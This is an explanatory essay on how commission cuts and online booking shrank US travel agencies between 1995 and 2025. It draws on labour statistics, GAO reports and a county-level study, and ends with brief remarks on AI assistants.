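# What happened to travel agents, stockbrokers and other intermediaries when advice was automated, and what it suggests for AI

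## What intermediaries sell and how their jobs and pay are counted

An intermediary is a person or firm that buyers or sellers pay to act between them by finding options, giving advice, arranging the deal or sorting out problems afterwards. Since the 1970s, travel agents, stockbrokers, financial advisers, insurance agents and estate agents have all lost some of this work to cheaper substitutes. Discount brokers came first, followed by booking sites, price comparison sites, property portals and robo-advisers (online services that choose and maintain an investment portfolio by fixed rules, with little or no human contact). The number of jobs lost, the kind of client who stayed and the effect on pay differ a lot between occupations. These histories matter again because AI assistants, programs built on large language models that answer questions and give advice in conversation, now do some of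 the same work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of travel agents, *Travel Agents*, already lists AI tools among the things that may limit demand for them.

### Four things for sale

An intermediary can sell four separate services: finding options, recommending one, carrying out the transaction, and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. Travel agents provide all four. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they look up fares and schedules, work out what a client wants, book flights and hotels, and make other arrangements if plans change before or during the trip.

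Bailey and Bakos (1997), in *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries*, drew up a similar list. Their intermediaries match buyers with sellers, handle payments and documents, and provide trust, as when a travel agent protects customers in case a financially weak airline collapses. They added bundling, such as selling a hotel, a flight and ground transport as one package. Their "matching" covers both finding and recommending. The two are worth separating because software got good at finding long before it got good at recommending.

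Suppose a family wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon in August, and the grandmother walks slowly. A travel agent in 1990 would have searched the airlines' reservation system, steered the family away from a 50-minute connection, taken payment, printed the tickets, and answered the phone when the first flight ran late. A booking site is a self-service tool, meaning software that lets customers do for themselves what an intermediary did. It finds more itineraries than the agent could, and it takes payment and issues tickets at any hour. Its recommendations are limited, since it can sort by price or travel time but doesn't account for the grandmother's slow walking. If the family misses the connection, they have to queue at the airline's desk themselves. This family is worse off with the site than with the agent, but the site is excellent for a lone traveller with hand luggage on a nonstop flight,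 who has little need for the agent's advice or help with delays.

Customers rarely bought the four things separately. One reason, according to Singh (2000) in the draft textbook chapter *Intermediaries*, is that the knowledge that helps with one task helps with the others. An estate agent who knows a neighbourhood can find a house, help settle a price and coordinate the inspector and the lender. An agent who found the house but could not draw up a standard sale agreement would be worth much less to the buyer. But once software does part of this work almost for free, intermediaries have to find out what customers will pay for the rest.

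### Who pays, and what that does to the advice

A commission is a payment to an intermediary for each sale, usually from the seller and often a percentage of the price. Before US airlines began cutting their commissions in 1995, many travellers used an agent without being billed. Other intermediaries charge the customer directly. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, lists several ways of charging, including hourly rates, monthly retainers, flat annual fees and a percentage of the assets under management (the money the adviser looks after). Almost all US investment advisers charge at least some clients a percentage of assets, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022). On a $100,000 investment that earns 4% a year, a 1% yearly fee costs $28,000 over 20 years, according to *Fees and Commissions*,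 a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms.

Each way of paying intermediaries rewards something different. An adviser who charges a percentage of assets has no reason to push needless trades, but has much more reason to seek rich clients. At 1%, a client with $50,000 pays $500 a year and a client with $2 million pays $20,000, for work that may not take much longer. A flat fee doesn't depend on which product the client buys, but small customers see the bill, and some will decide to go without advice. A commission spares them the bill, but it rewards the intermediary for closing a sale, and more for some products than for others.

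*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) reports what happened when trained people visited life insurance agents in India and asked what to buy. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. In India at the time, a term policy plus an ordinary savings account could give more than six times the value of a whole life policy. In 60 pilot visits the customers described needs that term insurance suited, and agents recommended it 9% of the time. In the main experiments agents recommended the worse product in 60% to 90% of visits, depending on the set-up. Their pay explains much of this. In one insurer's partnership with a bank, first-year commission was capped at 35% of the premium for whole life and 25% for term, and whole life premiums were much higher.

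Agents also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs, even when the more suitable product would have paid them more, probably because contradicting a customer can lose the sale, and an agent on commission then earns nothing. Forcing agents to reveal their commissions did not help much. When the Indian regulator required disclosure for one type of investment-linked policy in July 2010, agents switched to recommending whole life policies, where commissions were high and still hidden. Competition worked better. Agents gave better advice to customers who mentioned having already spoken to another agent.

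These agents each sold for a single insurer, so the numbers should not be applied to other countries, but the bias seems to run in the same direction elsewhere. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different portfolios to American financial advisers. The auditors made more than 450 visits in the Boston and New York areas, according to Schoar (2025). Advisers pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

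Still, commissions fund advice that customers might never pay for directly, and they give agents a reason to persuade people to buy insurance that they need but would otherwise put off. Anagol and colleagues acknowledge that benefit but did not try to measure it.

### Search costs and the forecasts of the 1990s

People pay intermediaries in large part to reduce search costs, which *Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019) defines as the costs of looking for information. The idea goes back to *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961), which pointed out that even identical goods sell at different prices. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet.

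Stigler's simplest example has half the sellers asking $2 and the other half $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. With two quotes, the chance that both are $3 is one in four, so the lower of the two averages $2.25, a saving of 25 cents. A third quote saves another 12.5 cents and a fourth about 6. A sensible buyer stops when the likely saving from another quote isn't worth the time it takes, so people search more for expensive things.

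A specialist can search for many people at once. If 100 buyers each contact 20 sellers, they make 2,000 contacts. If an intermediary gathers the information from the 20 sellers and passes it to the 100 buyers, 120 contacts are enough. Bailey and Bakos make this argument in general form, and Stigler had already described specialized dealers as an answer to the same problem.

If networks made searching nearly free, specialists seemed likely to disappear. This is called disintermediation, the removal of an intermediary because buyers and sellers deal directly. The term first described bank customers pulling out their deposits, and internet entrepreneurs adopted it in the 1990s (American Banker, *The End on Intermediaries?*). The best-known forecast came from Benjamin and Wigand (1995), in *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*. Their example was a shirt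 that cost the consumer $52.72 through a wholesaler and a retailer, $41.34 without the wholesaler, and $20.45 directly from the manufacturer. They wrote that all intermediaries between maker and consumer might be under threat, most likely over about ten years. According to Singh, the business writer Don Tapscott named travel agents and real estate brokers as endangered in *The Digital Economy* (1996). In a 1995 passage that Elon University has collected, Bill Gates of Microsoft expected the network itself to become "the universal middleman".

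Gates's phrase is more accurate than the slogan about middlemen disappearing, because it leaves a middleman in place. Benjamin and Wigand likewise noted that in airline reservations, the firms running the electronic market had kept high profits while the airlines' margins shrank.

Other researchers objected at once. In 1995, Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield argued the forecasters had assumed that the cost of making a deal would fall to zero and that a deal is a single indivisible act (summarized in Rensmann and Klein, 2011, *Sarkar, Butler & Steinfield (1995) "Intermediaries and Cybermediaries" Revisited*). Without those assumptions, disintermediation is one of four possible outcomes. In the other three, producers who already sold directly go on doing so, old intermediaries come out stronger, or new online ones appear. The Lisbon trip contradicts the second assumption, since the booking site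 took over some parts of the agent's work and left others.

Bailey and Bakos found some early support for the rebuttal in reports on thirteen firms in electronic markets. The firms thought that wholesale bundling was no more important online than before, but that secure identification and exchanging messages between buyers and suppliers were. The evidence is weak because it came from MBA students' class projects and the firms rated themselves. Later evidence on prices is stronger. Goldfarb and Tucker conclude from many studies that online prices fell but still differed widely between sellers. Shoppers stop looking sooner than simple models imply, and sellers can make comparison harder, for instance by hiding shipping fees until the last page.

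### How statisticians count the jobs

Published figures disagree about whether intermediaries disappeared. The standard US source for pay and employment by occupation is a survey of employers, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*. The bureau samples about 1.1 million workplaces and contacts them in six batches over three years. The survey counts commissions as wages and excludes the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated firms. About two thirds of the workplaces respond, and statisticians model the data for the rest. The May 2025 figures use answers going back to November 2022, so a sudden change in the mix of jobs inside firms takes a while to show up.

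The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a wider count for its ten-year projections. It starts with payroll sources, which count jobs, and adds the self-employed from a household survey, which counts people. This method gives 61,500 travel agents in 2025, of whom 12%, or roughly 7,400, were self-employed. The median pay published with this count, $50,160, covers only employees. The bureau cautions that its projection methods suit gradual change and not "extremely rapid structural change", which is a good reason not to read its outlook as a forecast of AI's effects.

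Trade bodies and licensing authorities keep their own counts. A trade body counts its dues-paying members and can stop publishing the figure at any time. The National Association of Realtors, the main body for American estate agents, took its membership figures off its public website in early 2024 and had stopped sharing them by the end of that year (Real Estate News, *NAR report touts transparency, but a key omission remains*, 2026). A licence register counts everyone with a valid licence, including people who haven't sold a house in years.

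For American estate agents the gaps are enormous:

| Source | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey, 2025 | Employees in the real estate and rental industry | 198,970 |
| Base figure for projections, 2024 | Employees and the self-employed | 532,200 |
| National Association of Realtors, 2026 | Members | 1,438,569 |
| California licence register, July 2026 | Licence holders in one state | 422,234 |

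The payroll number is the sum of the brokers and sales agents in a Bureau of Labor Statistics table for the industry, and the larger government number comes from the bureau's *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*. RISMedia's *NAR Reports Realtors Remain Resilient Through Tides of Change* gives the membership total, and the California Department of Real Estate's *Licensee/Examinee Statistics for Fiscal Year 2026/2027* (2026) gives the register figure. All four numbers can be right, because most American estate agents are self-employed and the payroll survey leaves most of them out. Its pay figures therefore describe only the minority on a payroll.

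The same problem led to a dispute about travel agents. In 2015 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that the number of US agents had fallen by more than half in 15 years. Gollan (2016) replied in a trade magazine article, *Business Insider Report Slamming Agents Relies on Faulty Numbers*, that the official statistics left out at least 40,000 independent contractors, as estimated by ASTA, the agents' own association. On that estimate McKinsey's count was nearly 40% too low. This is a fair criticism of the count but a weaker one of the reported fall, because Gollan doesn't say how many contractors there were 15 years earlier. If there were also 40,000 then, the number of agents would still have fallen steeply. McKinsey would have overstated the fall if many agents had moved from salaried jobs to contract work at home, since they would drop out of the payroll count while still selling trips.

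### When average pay rises and nobody gets a raise

Average pay can be misleading because it changes when people leave or enter an occupation, even if those who stay get no raise or cut. This is called a selection effect. For example, if six of ten agents earn $30,000 and four earn $60,000, the average is $42,000. If a booking site then takes over the simple work and five of the low-paid agents leave, the average for the remaining five is $54,000. Average pay has risen 29%, although nobody has had a raise.

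The median, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its headline pay figures, does not avoid this problem. In this example it doubles from $30,000 to $60,000.

Average pay can also rise because the people who stay earn more than they used to, for instance if software takes over the inexpert tasks that most people could do and leaves the expert ones. Published averages don't show whether this happened or lower-paid workers left. Following the same agents from year to year would show it. Without that data, if average pay jumps while an occupation shrinks, some of the jump is probably due to lower-paid workers leaving. Departures can also lower the published figures. If the best-paid employees leave to set up on their own, they drop out of the payroll survey, and median pay falls even though every one of them may be earning more than before.

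## Travel agents: commission cuts and online booking, 1995 to 2012

Between 2000 and 2011 the number of travel agents on US payrolls fell by almost half. Online booking, the usual explanation, is partly right. Airlines had also started cutting agents' commissions in 1995, a year before they sold tickets on their own websites. The closures that followed match those cuts better than they match the spread of online shopping from place to place.

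### How an agency earned its money

Airlines built computer reservation systems in the late 1960s for their own staff and began putting terminals in travel agencies in the mid-1970s. American Airlines owned Sabre and United owned Apollo. An agent with a terminal could look up fares and free seats on many airlines and book without phoning them. The airline paid the system's owner a booking fee for each flight, according to *Airline Ticketing* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. At $4 a flight, a return trip of four flights, with one connection each way, cost the airline $16. Agents paid nothing to search, and the busiest agencies often got the equipment free. Airlines that owned a system could display their own flights more favourably until federal rules stopped this in 1984.

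Travel agencies earned most of their income from commission. GAO's *Domestic Aviation* (1999) puts the average commission at about 8% of the ticket price in 1978, when the US deregulated air fares and agents sold about half of all tickets. Airlines then competed for agents' business, and by the early 1990s the standard "base" commission was 10%. In 1993 agents sold 85% of tickets. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Recommendations Concerning Travel Agents* (2005) explains that the commission was part of the fare, so travellers paid the same whether they bought from an agent or from the airline. Travellers therefore had no financial reason to skip the agent.

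On top of the base commission, airlines paid "overrides", bonuses for agencies that beat a sales target. Large agencies got most of these, and many small ones got none. Overrides gave agents a reason to favour one airline over another. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides* that overrides could lead agents to give passengers incomplete information, and that passengers were unlikely to know about the bonuses.

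Air tickets made up 61% of agencies' sales in 1995, so the typical agency depended on a commission rate that a few airlines set and could change without the agencies' consent.

### From $80 to nothing

Airlines had good reason to want lower commissions, which were their fourth-largest expense, after labour, fuel and aircraft, and reached 10.9% of operating costs in 1993. Selling through agencies cost 15% to 19% of passenger revenue once overrides, booking fees and card charges were included, according to Aviation Strategy's *Distribution and channel management*.

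In February 1995 Delta announced that it would pay travel agents no more than $50 in commission on a domestic ticket, and other airlines followed. Congress later set up the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry to study the agents' troubles. *The Travel Agency System Today* (National Commission, 2002) found that the cap took most agents by surprise because the pay structure had not changed for 15 years.

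Agents could have responded to the cap by steering passengers to airlines that still paid the full commission. TWA restored the old commission after settling an antitrust case, but its sales did not rise, and it brought the cap back a few months later. Delta lost no agency business. After that, airlines had little to fear from cutting commissions again.

The table shows the commission over time on a $300 and an $800 domestic ticket. In 1998 a typical one-way business fare was $454 and the lowest discount fare averaged $121, so the $800 ticket is roughly a business trip and the $300 ticket a holiday.

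| From | Rule | $800 ticket | $300 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 10% | $80 | $30 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $50 | $30 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $50 | $24 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $40 | $15 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $20 | $15 |
| March 2002 | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

The cuts first affected agencies that sold expensive business tickets, and later those that sold cheaper holiday tickets. The 1995 cap reduced the commission on the $800 business ticket by $30 but didn't affect the holiday ticket. The 1997 cut to 8% reduced the commission on the holiday ticket by $6. It didn't change the commission on the business ticket, because 8% of $800 is $64, still above the cap. International tickets had a separate $100 cap from November 1998. According to Knowledge at Wharton, eight of the ten largest US airlines, all except Alaska and Southwest,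 stopped paying base commission in March 2002. Agencies with high sales still received overrides, and the National Commission understood that airlines had raised them.

The average domestic airline commission fell from 10.05% in 1994 to 6.57% in April 1999, according to GAO. By August 2001 it was 3.75%, according to Ruden's (2001) testimony for ASTA, the travel agents' association. GAO estimated that agencies would have earned up to $4.3 billion more between 1995 and 1998 at the old rates, assuming that airlines passed none of the savings on to passengers. If fares fell, agents recovered some of the loss by selling more tickets.

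Agencies' total commission income kept rising after the first cap because the value of the tickets they sold was growing. It peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997 and had fallen to $4.8 billion by 2000, even though their ticket sales set a record that year.

### Why airlines could keep cutting

For decades airlines had found it cheaper to use agents than to employ their own large sales forces. Airlines also had to get paper tickets to passengers, so one selling online would have had to post each ticket or hand it over at the airport. Electronic tickets, which replaced the paper ticket with a confirmation number, removed that need. They arrived in 1995, the same year as the first commission cap. Rein, Gelhausen and Hornick (2005) describe the cap and ticketless travel as parts of a single attempt by the airlines to take back control of distribution. By 1999 e-tickets made up somewhere between 30%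 and 60% of all tickets.

Airlines put information on their websites in 1995 and began taking bookings there a year later. In 1999 a booking through a traditional agent cost an airline $45.93 on average, compared with $23.40 on its own website and $25.12 through an online agency such as Expedia. By 2002 the averages had fallen to $30.66, $11.75 and $19.43. Traditional agents remained more expensive partly because they often held seats for undecided customers, then cancelled and rebooked them, and the airline paid a fee for each change.

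Airlines gave travellers reasons to book online. American offered up to 1,000 bonus miles for booking online, and Northwest charged $50 for a paper ticket. The strongest incentive was the web-only fare, which agents usually could not sell. Agents told the National Commission that these fares were sometimes hundreds of dollars below any on their screens. Booking fees averaged only about $11 a ticket, so avoiding them could not explain such gaps. The National Commission concluded that airlines were using the fares to draw customers away from agents, and that this was ordinary competition as long as airlines did not collude. Besides cutting costs, airlines wanted to keep passengers loyal, which was harder when agents compared fares. In June 2001 the five largest airlines opened their own online agency, Orbitz.

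Between 1999 and 2002, the share of tickets that travellers booked online rose from 7% to 30%, according to GAO, while traditional agents' share fell from 67% to 46%. Airlines sold the rest, about a quarter throughout the period, by phone.

### Charging the customer

Agents replaced part of the lost commission with service fees. Fewer than 3% of ASTA's members charged them before 1995. By 2000, 88% did, and the average fee for issuing an air ticket was $13, according to Heartland Information Research's *E-Commerce's Impact on the Travel Agency Industry* (2001), a study for the US Small Business Administration. Nearly half of the agencies charged $10 or less.

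At first, service fees nearly made up for the commission cuts on cheap tickets. In 2000 an agent selling a $300 ticket earned $15 in commission and an average fee of $13, for a total of $28, compared with $30 before the cuts. On an $800 ticket the agent earned $53, compared with $80. After March 2002 only the fee was left, and the agent would have had to more than double it to earn $30 on the cheaper ticket. A consultant to the National Commission found that customers tolerated fees of up to $25, but expected strong resistance from leisure travellers at $40.

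The fee also made agents visibly more expensive than airlines, which added no charge for selling seats on their own websites, although those sales still cost them something. Some agents asked for "net" fares that excluded the cost of selling, so that every seller would add its own charge openly. Several witnesses objected that forcing airlines to do this would be a step back towards fare regulation.

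Agencies also had trouble collecting the fee, because the airlines' clearing house made them bill it separately. Customers found a second, unexpected charge on their card statement, sometimes a month later. Agents asked for a box on the ticket that would combine the two charges, but the U.S. Department of Transportation decided that it had no authority to order one. Some agencies gave up on flights and concentrated on cruises, where they still earned commissions of 15% to 18%.

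### Which agencies closed

The number of travel agency firms fell from 23,937 in 1994 to 18,425 at the end of 2001 and 16,470 in June 2002, a drop of 31% overall, according to the National Commission. The number of offices fell by only 21%, because some firms had several.

GAO gives a higher count of 33,715 agencies at the peak in 1996, which apparently includes branches. Both counts cover only agencies accredited to issue airline tickets, so part of the fall comes from agencies that stopped selling flights, for example to sell cruises, but stayed open. ASTA estimated in 1999 that as many as 10,000 agencies were outside the count.

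Small agencies did much worse than large ones. GAO found that air ticket sales at agencies selling less than $2 million a year fell 32% between 1995 and 2002. Sales at agencies selling more than $50 million nearly doubled, although their number stayed about the same. These large agencies made up less than 1% of all agencies but sold almost 60% of the tickets.

Large agencies had more corporate customers and more bargaining power than small ones. Companies often required staff to use a contracted agency, and less than 10% of corporate travel was booked online. Business itineraries were complicated and changed at short notice, which suited an agent better than a website. Small agencies served more holidaymakers, whose simple trips, planned well ahead, were the easiest to book online. As commissions fell, large agencies persuaded the reservation systems to pay them for bookings. The average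 amount that each system paid to agencies rose from $22.3 million in 1995 to $233.4 million in 2002. Overrides also went mainly to large agencies.

### A model of cheaper searching

*E-commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries* (Goldmanis, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2008) offers a more general reason why small sellers suffer when searching gets easier. Each buyer in its model knows the range of prices but not which seller charges what and, like Stigler's buyers, keeps searching until another quote isn't worth the trouble.

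In Stigler's example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer quoted $3 has an even chance of saving $1 by asking another seller, so another quote is worth 50 cents on average. If getting that quote costs 60 cents, the buyer pays the $3. If a website cuts the cost to 40 cents, the buyer keeps looking and the $3 seller loses the sale.

Sellers in the model have different costs and can change their prices in response. In the version that the researchers solve exactly, buyers' search costs are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, and each seller's best price is halfway between its own cost and the highest price any buyer would accept. If that highest price is $100, an agency that can serve a customer for $40 charges $70 and makes $30 on each sale, while one that can do so for $80 charges $90 and makes $10. The number of customers is proportional to the profit per sale,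 so the cheaper agency has three times as many.

Now searching gets easier and the ceiling drops to $90. The agencies charge $65 and $85, their margins shrink to $25 and $5, and the cheaper agency has five times as many customers as the other. The expensive agency can no longer cover its fixed costs, such as rent, so it closes. The cheapest sellers can earn higher profits than before, because they gain enough customers to make up for the smaller margin. The equations do not determine whether the total number of sellers falls, but it fell in every simulation the researchers ran.

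The model assumes that buyers look for a cheaper seller, so it fits bookshops or car dealers better than travel agents. In 1994 all agents sold tickets at the same fare, so buyers had no cheaper agent to find. The model also leaves out online-only sellers, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What the county data show

Goldmanis and colleagues tested the model on Census Bureau counts of offices by county from 1994 to 2003. They could not observe agencies' costs, so they used size as a stand-in, assuming that more efficient businesses are usually bigger. The number of US travel agency offices rose slightly to 29,452 in 1997, then fell 36% to 18,860 in 2003.

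| Employees in the office | 1994 | 1997 | 2003 | Change, 1994 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 18,186 | 19,183 | 12,865 | −29% |
| 5 to 9 | 6,774 | 6,758 | 3,556 | −48% |
| 10 to 19 | 2,121 | 2,332 | 1,430 | −33% |
| 20 to 49 | 759 | 834 | 653 | −14% |
| 50 to 99 | 169 | 206 | 182 | +8% |
| 100 or more | 109 | 139 | 174 | +60% |
| All offices | 28,118 | 29,452 | 18,860 | −33% |

The paper's text puts growth among the largest offices at 70%, but its own counts give 60%. The data do not follow individual offices, so some of the apparent losses among offices with five to nine staff may be offices that shrank below five and moved into the smallest group. That would make the smallest group's decline look milder than it was.

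To find out whether the internet was responsible, the researchers grouped the counties into 345 market areas and used a survey that asked about 55,000 people when they had first bought something online. Their first regression compares each area with itself over time and allows for changes in overall local employment. When the share of people buying online rose by 15 percentage points, the number of offices with one to four employees fell by about 13%. The fall was about 21% for offices with five to nine employees, 12% for those with 10 to 19 and 5% for those with 20 to 49. For larger offices, the estimates were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

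This result fits the model, but it is weak evidence that online shopping caused agencies to close. Online shopping was spreading and agencies were closing everywhere at the same time, so any other condition that steadily worsened for agents would have produced the same pattern.

The second regression deals with this by adding a separate term for each year, which absorbs nationwide changes in that year. It therefore tests whether areas where online shopping spread unusually fast also lost unusually many agencies. None of the eight estimates differs significantly from zero. For all offices together, an extra 15 points of online shopping went with about 0.5% more offices, with a 95% range from a 2% fall to a 3% rise. That rules out a large local effect on the number of agencies. The estimates for the biggest offices are much less precise, and for those with 100 or more staff the range runs from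 an 18% fall to a 16% rise.

The same test gave a different result for bookshops. Where online shopping grew by an extra 15 points, there were about 5% fewer of them. Bookshops lost customers as people nearby went online, while travel agents earned commissions that airlines could cut everywhere at once. An agency in San Francisco, where people took to the internet early, got the same cut on the same day as one in a town where hardly anyone shopped online. The researchers knew of no airline that cut commissions more in places where online buying grew faster. They concluded that the internet drove the closures mostly indirectly, because airlines lowered commissions as more travellers bought tickets online. Small agencies closed first because their fixed costs were high for the number of tickets they sold.

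The survey averaged about 160 people per area, with far fewer in many areas, and it asked about any online purchase, not travel specifically. Such noisy measurements push estimates towards zero. The bookshop result came from the same survey, though, so noise is probably not the whole explanation. More importantly, the regression contains no data on commissions. Its year terms combine the effects of the commission cuts with those of web-only fares, the 2001 recession and the September 11 attacks. The result shows that the cause was nationwide, but other evidence is needed to show that it was mainly the commission cuts.

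### Jobs from 2000 to 2012

The number of travel agents fell 46%, from 124,030 in 2000 (*2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, 2001) to 67,490 in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey. The figures for the years in between come from the 2002, May 2003, November 2004, May 2007 and May 2008 editions.

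The bureau also counts everyone who works in travel agencies, including managers, clerks and the unincorporated self-employed. The series is on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, under the title *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*, which does not mention travel agencies.

| Year | Travel agents on payrolls | Everyone working in travel agencies |
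|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124,030 | 185,200 |
| 2002 | 104,550 | 144,500 |
| 2003 | 103,840 | 132,900 |
| 2004 | 88,480 | 129,400 |
| 2007 | 85,580 | 120,900 |
| 2008 | 86,420 | 121,100 |
| 2011 | 67,490 | 97,300 |

The wider count, which includes self-employed people, was 99,700 in 2012, also 46% below 2000. The count that leaves them out fell just as far, so a move from payrolls to self-employment probably explains little of the fall. Gollan complains that official statistics miss independent contractors, and both counts may still miss people who sell trips from home on the side.

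The travel news site Skift published another set of bureau figures, for "total employed", which gives 111,000 in 2007 and 73,000 in 2012. The payroll survey figure for 2007 is 85,580. Taking the start and end figures from different series can make the fall look much larger or smaller than it was.

### How much was the internet?

The evidence suggests that commission cuts caused the agency closures up to the end of 2000. Agencies' ticket sales were still growing, so a shortage of travellers cannot be the reason, but their commission income fell 28% between 1997 and 2000. Airlines were not cutting commissions out of desperation, since they made operating profits of $8.6 billion in 1997, the year they lowered the rate to 8%. Heartland Information Research also blamed the closures mainly on the commission cuts, and noted that only 7% of travel sales were online in 2000.

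Even online agencies needed the commissions. PCTravel, which Heartland calls the first online agency in the country, shut down in 1997 after three years, soon after airlines capped commissions on online bookings and the reservation system it used raised fees. "Consumers were treating us like a public library," its chairman said. People looked up flights on the site and then booked with the airline.

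The internet also mattered. Airlines could cut commissions to zero in 2002 because passengers had other ways to buy a ticket. Southwest's figures also suggest that travellers would have moved online even without the commission cuts. It kept paying agents 10% with no cap after its rivals cut their rates in 1997, and it did not join the cut to zero in March 2002. Yet in 2002 its website brought in 46% of its passenger revenue and agents only 20%. This evidence is only suggestive, because Southwest may have relied less on agents than other airlines to begin with.

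The causes of the agencies' decline in 2001 and 2002 are very hard to separate. The country was in recession, the September 11 attacks frightened people off flying, and airlines cut the commission cap to $20 and then stopped paying commission. Agencies' air ticket sales fell 16% in 2001 and their commissions fell 25%. In the first eight months of 2002, domestic fares were 11.6% lower than a year earlier and airlines carried 11.1% fewer passengers, which would have hurt agents even at the old commission rates. In the first half of that year, 1,988 agency offices closed voluntarily, 32% more than in the same months of 2001. About 45% of the offices that disappeared between 1997 and 2003 had gone by the 2001 count. The recession and the attacks cannot explain most of those closures, but they probably brought forward many of the later ones. The airlines were also losing money by then, so the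 bad economy may be part of the reason they stopped paying commission. The National Commission did not propose a rescue. Its final report blamed the agents' problems on economic forces that regulation could not control, according to TravelMole's *Report rules out help for US agents* (2002).

Travel agency jobs did not come back when people started flying again, which suggests that the recession and the attacks were not the main causes of the losses. Payroll numbers kept falling until late 2004, then barely moved for nearly four years, even as online booking kept growing. They dropped by another 22% between 2008 and 2011, after the financial crisis, and the wider count shows only a slight recovery by 2012. Each downturn seems to have closed agencies that were already struggling on fees and low commissions. When demand returned, most of it went to websites, so there was little reason to open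 new agencies to replace them.

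## Travel agents who stayed: specialization, numbers and pay

After most large airlines stopped paying base commission in 2002, agents needed products whose sellers still paid them, or clients who would pay a fee. They found these in cruises, expensive or complicated holidays, group trips and company travel. The number of employed travel agents fell by more than half between 2000 and 2025, but their pay relative to other workers has changed surprisingly little.

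### What the remaining agents sell

Budget travellers mostly want a low price, which websites are good at finding. Richer clients care more about getting exactly the trip they want, as Saltzman argues in *Is A.I. Pushing Travel Advisors More Toward Luxury?* (2026). Commission also pushes agents towards richer clients. Americans plan to take almost four vacations over the coming year and to spend $5,655 on travel, or roughly $1,450 a trip, according to Travel Market Report, the trade magazine that published Saltzman's article. At a 10% commission, an agent earns about $145 for planning the trip, booking it and answering the phone when something goes wrong. Earning the occupation's median pay of $50,160 would take about 350 such trips a year, or 25 trips at $20,000 each.

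Cruise lines still paid agents a commission of at least 15%, so a couple's $4,000 cruise brought in $600 or more. A ship sails with the same number of cabins whether or not they are full, so a cruise line has a strong reason to keep an outside sales force. Buyers also have many choices to make, including the ship, the position of the cabin, the excursions and the flight to the port. In a blog post comparing travel agents with software engineers, Alderson writes that 75% of cruises are still sold offline, but gives no source or year. Some of those offline sales are made by the cruise lines themselves, by phone. In May 2023 sea and Great Lakes shipping companies, a category that includes cruise lines, directly employed 1,290 travel agents, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their average pay was $48,740, slightly below the $50,040 average for all employed agents.

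Luxury agents earn a high commission per trip and can offer things the public cannot book, such as room upgrades negotiated by a network of agencies. Alderson reports that one such network, Virtuoso, grew 211%, but the figure comes from Virtuoso and has no dates, so it is hard to compare with others. Agents also depend on other companies for this privileged access. In late 2026 ASTA was petitioning American Express to restore advisers' access to its privileges programmes, arguing that cardholders would otherwise have to choose between the benefits and involving their adviser in the booking.

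Group travel can pay an agent well even when the travellers are not rich. Julia Reviczky, who runs the agency Go Travel, told Saltzman about a group of people on fixed incomes who want to take cheap trips to RV parks together. If 30 people each pay $800, the total is $24,000, more than the luxury trip above, and the agent deals mainly with one organizer. The organizer could research the trip alone, perhaps with an AI tool, but would then have to make the arrangements and answer 29 people's questions. Other agents specialize in a shared interest or need. *Travel agents are back in business*, an article in the business newsletter The Hustle, mentions trips for mahjong players and for people with food allergies.

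Company travel survived as a business for agents partly because the employer chooses the agent and the traveller has to use it. Agents who work directly for such employers also earn more. In May 2023, those at management and technical consulting firms averaged $66,350 and those at computer systems firms $62,330, against $49,350 in the travel arrangement industry, where most agents work. Few agents have these jobs (70 at the computer systems firms). Such firms pay most of their staff well, so the gap probably overstates how much corporate travel work adds to pay.

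Luxury specialists are probably a minority of employed agents. Florida had 9,350 travel agents in May 2023, more than any other state and about one in six nationally. The 2,910 in and around Orlando earned $40,550 on average, 19% less than agents nationally, and their number had grown by half since 2020. Orlando's main attraction is its theme parks, so many of these agents probably sell ordinary family packages. The size of each niche is a guess, because the official figures do not cover what agents sell or how rich their clients are.

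### Jobs from 2011 to 2025

The long fall in jobs ended around 2010. The number of people working in travel agencies then rose slowly from 92,600 to 107,000 in 2019, before the pandemic stopped most travel. The table combines the two counts used above with FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), which comes from the government's household survey and covers women who work full time as employed travel agents.

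| Year | Travel agents on payrolls | Everyone working in travel agencies | Women employed full time as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124,030 | 185,200 | 79,000 |
| 2011 | 67,490 | 97,300 | 38,000 |
| 2019 | – | 107,000 | 44,000 |
| 2020 | 55,180 | 79,300 | 23,000 |
| 2021 | – | 68,900 | 23,000 |
| 2023 | 58,250 | 98,500 | 40,000 |
| 2024 | – | 97,900 | 49,000 |
| 2025 | about 54,000 | 93,800 | 48,000 |

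Travel agencies lost 36% of their jobs between 2019 and 2021, about as large a share as in the seven years after 2000. Most of those jobs came back by 2023, but in 2025 the total was still 12% below 2019 and falling. The number of women working full time recovered completely. That figure is less reliable because the household survey reaches few travel agents and its counts vary widely, from 39,000 in 2006 to 60,000 in 2007 and 45,000 in 2008.

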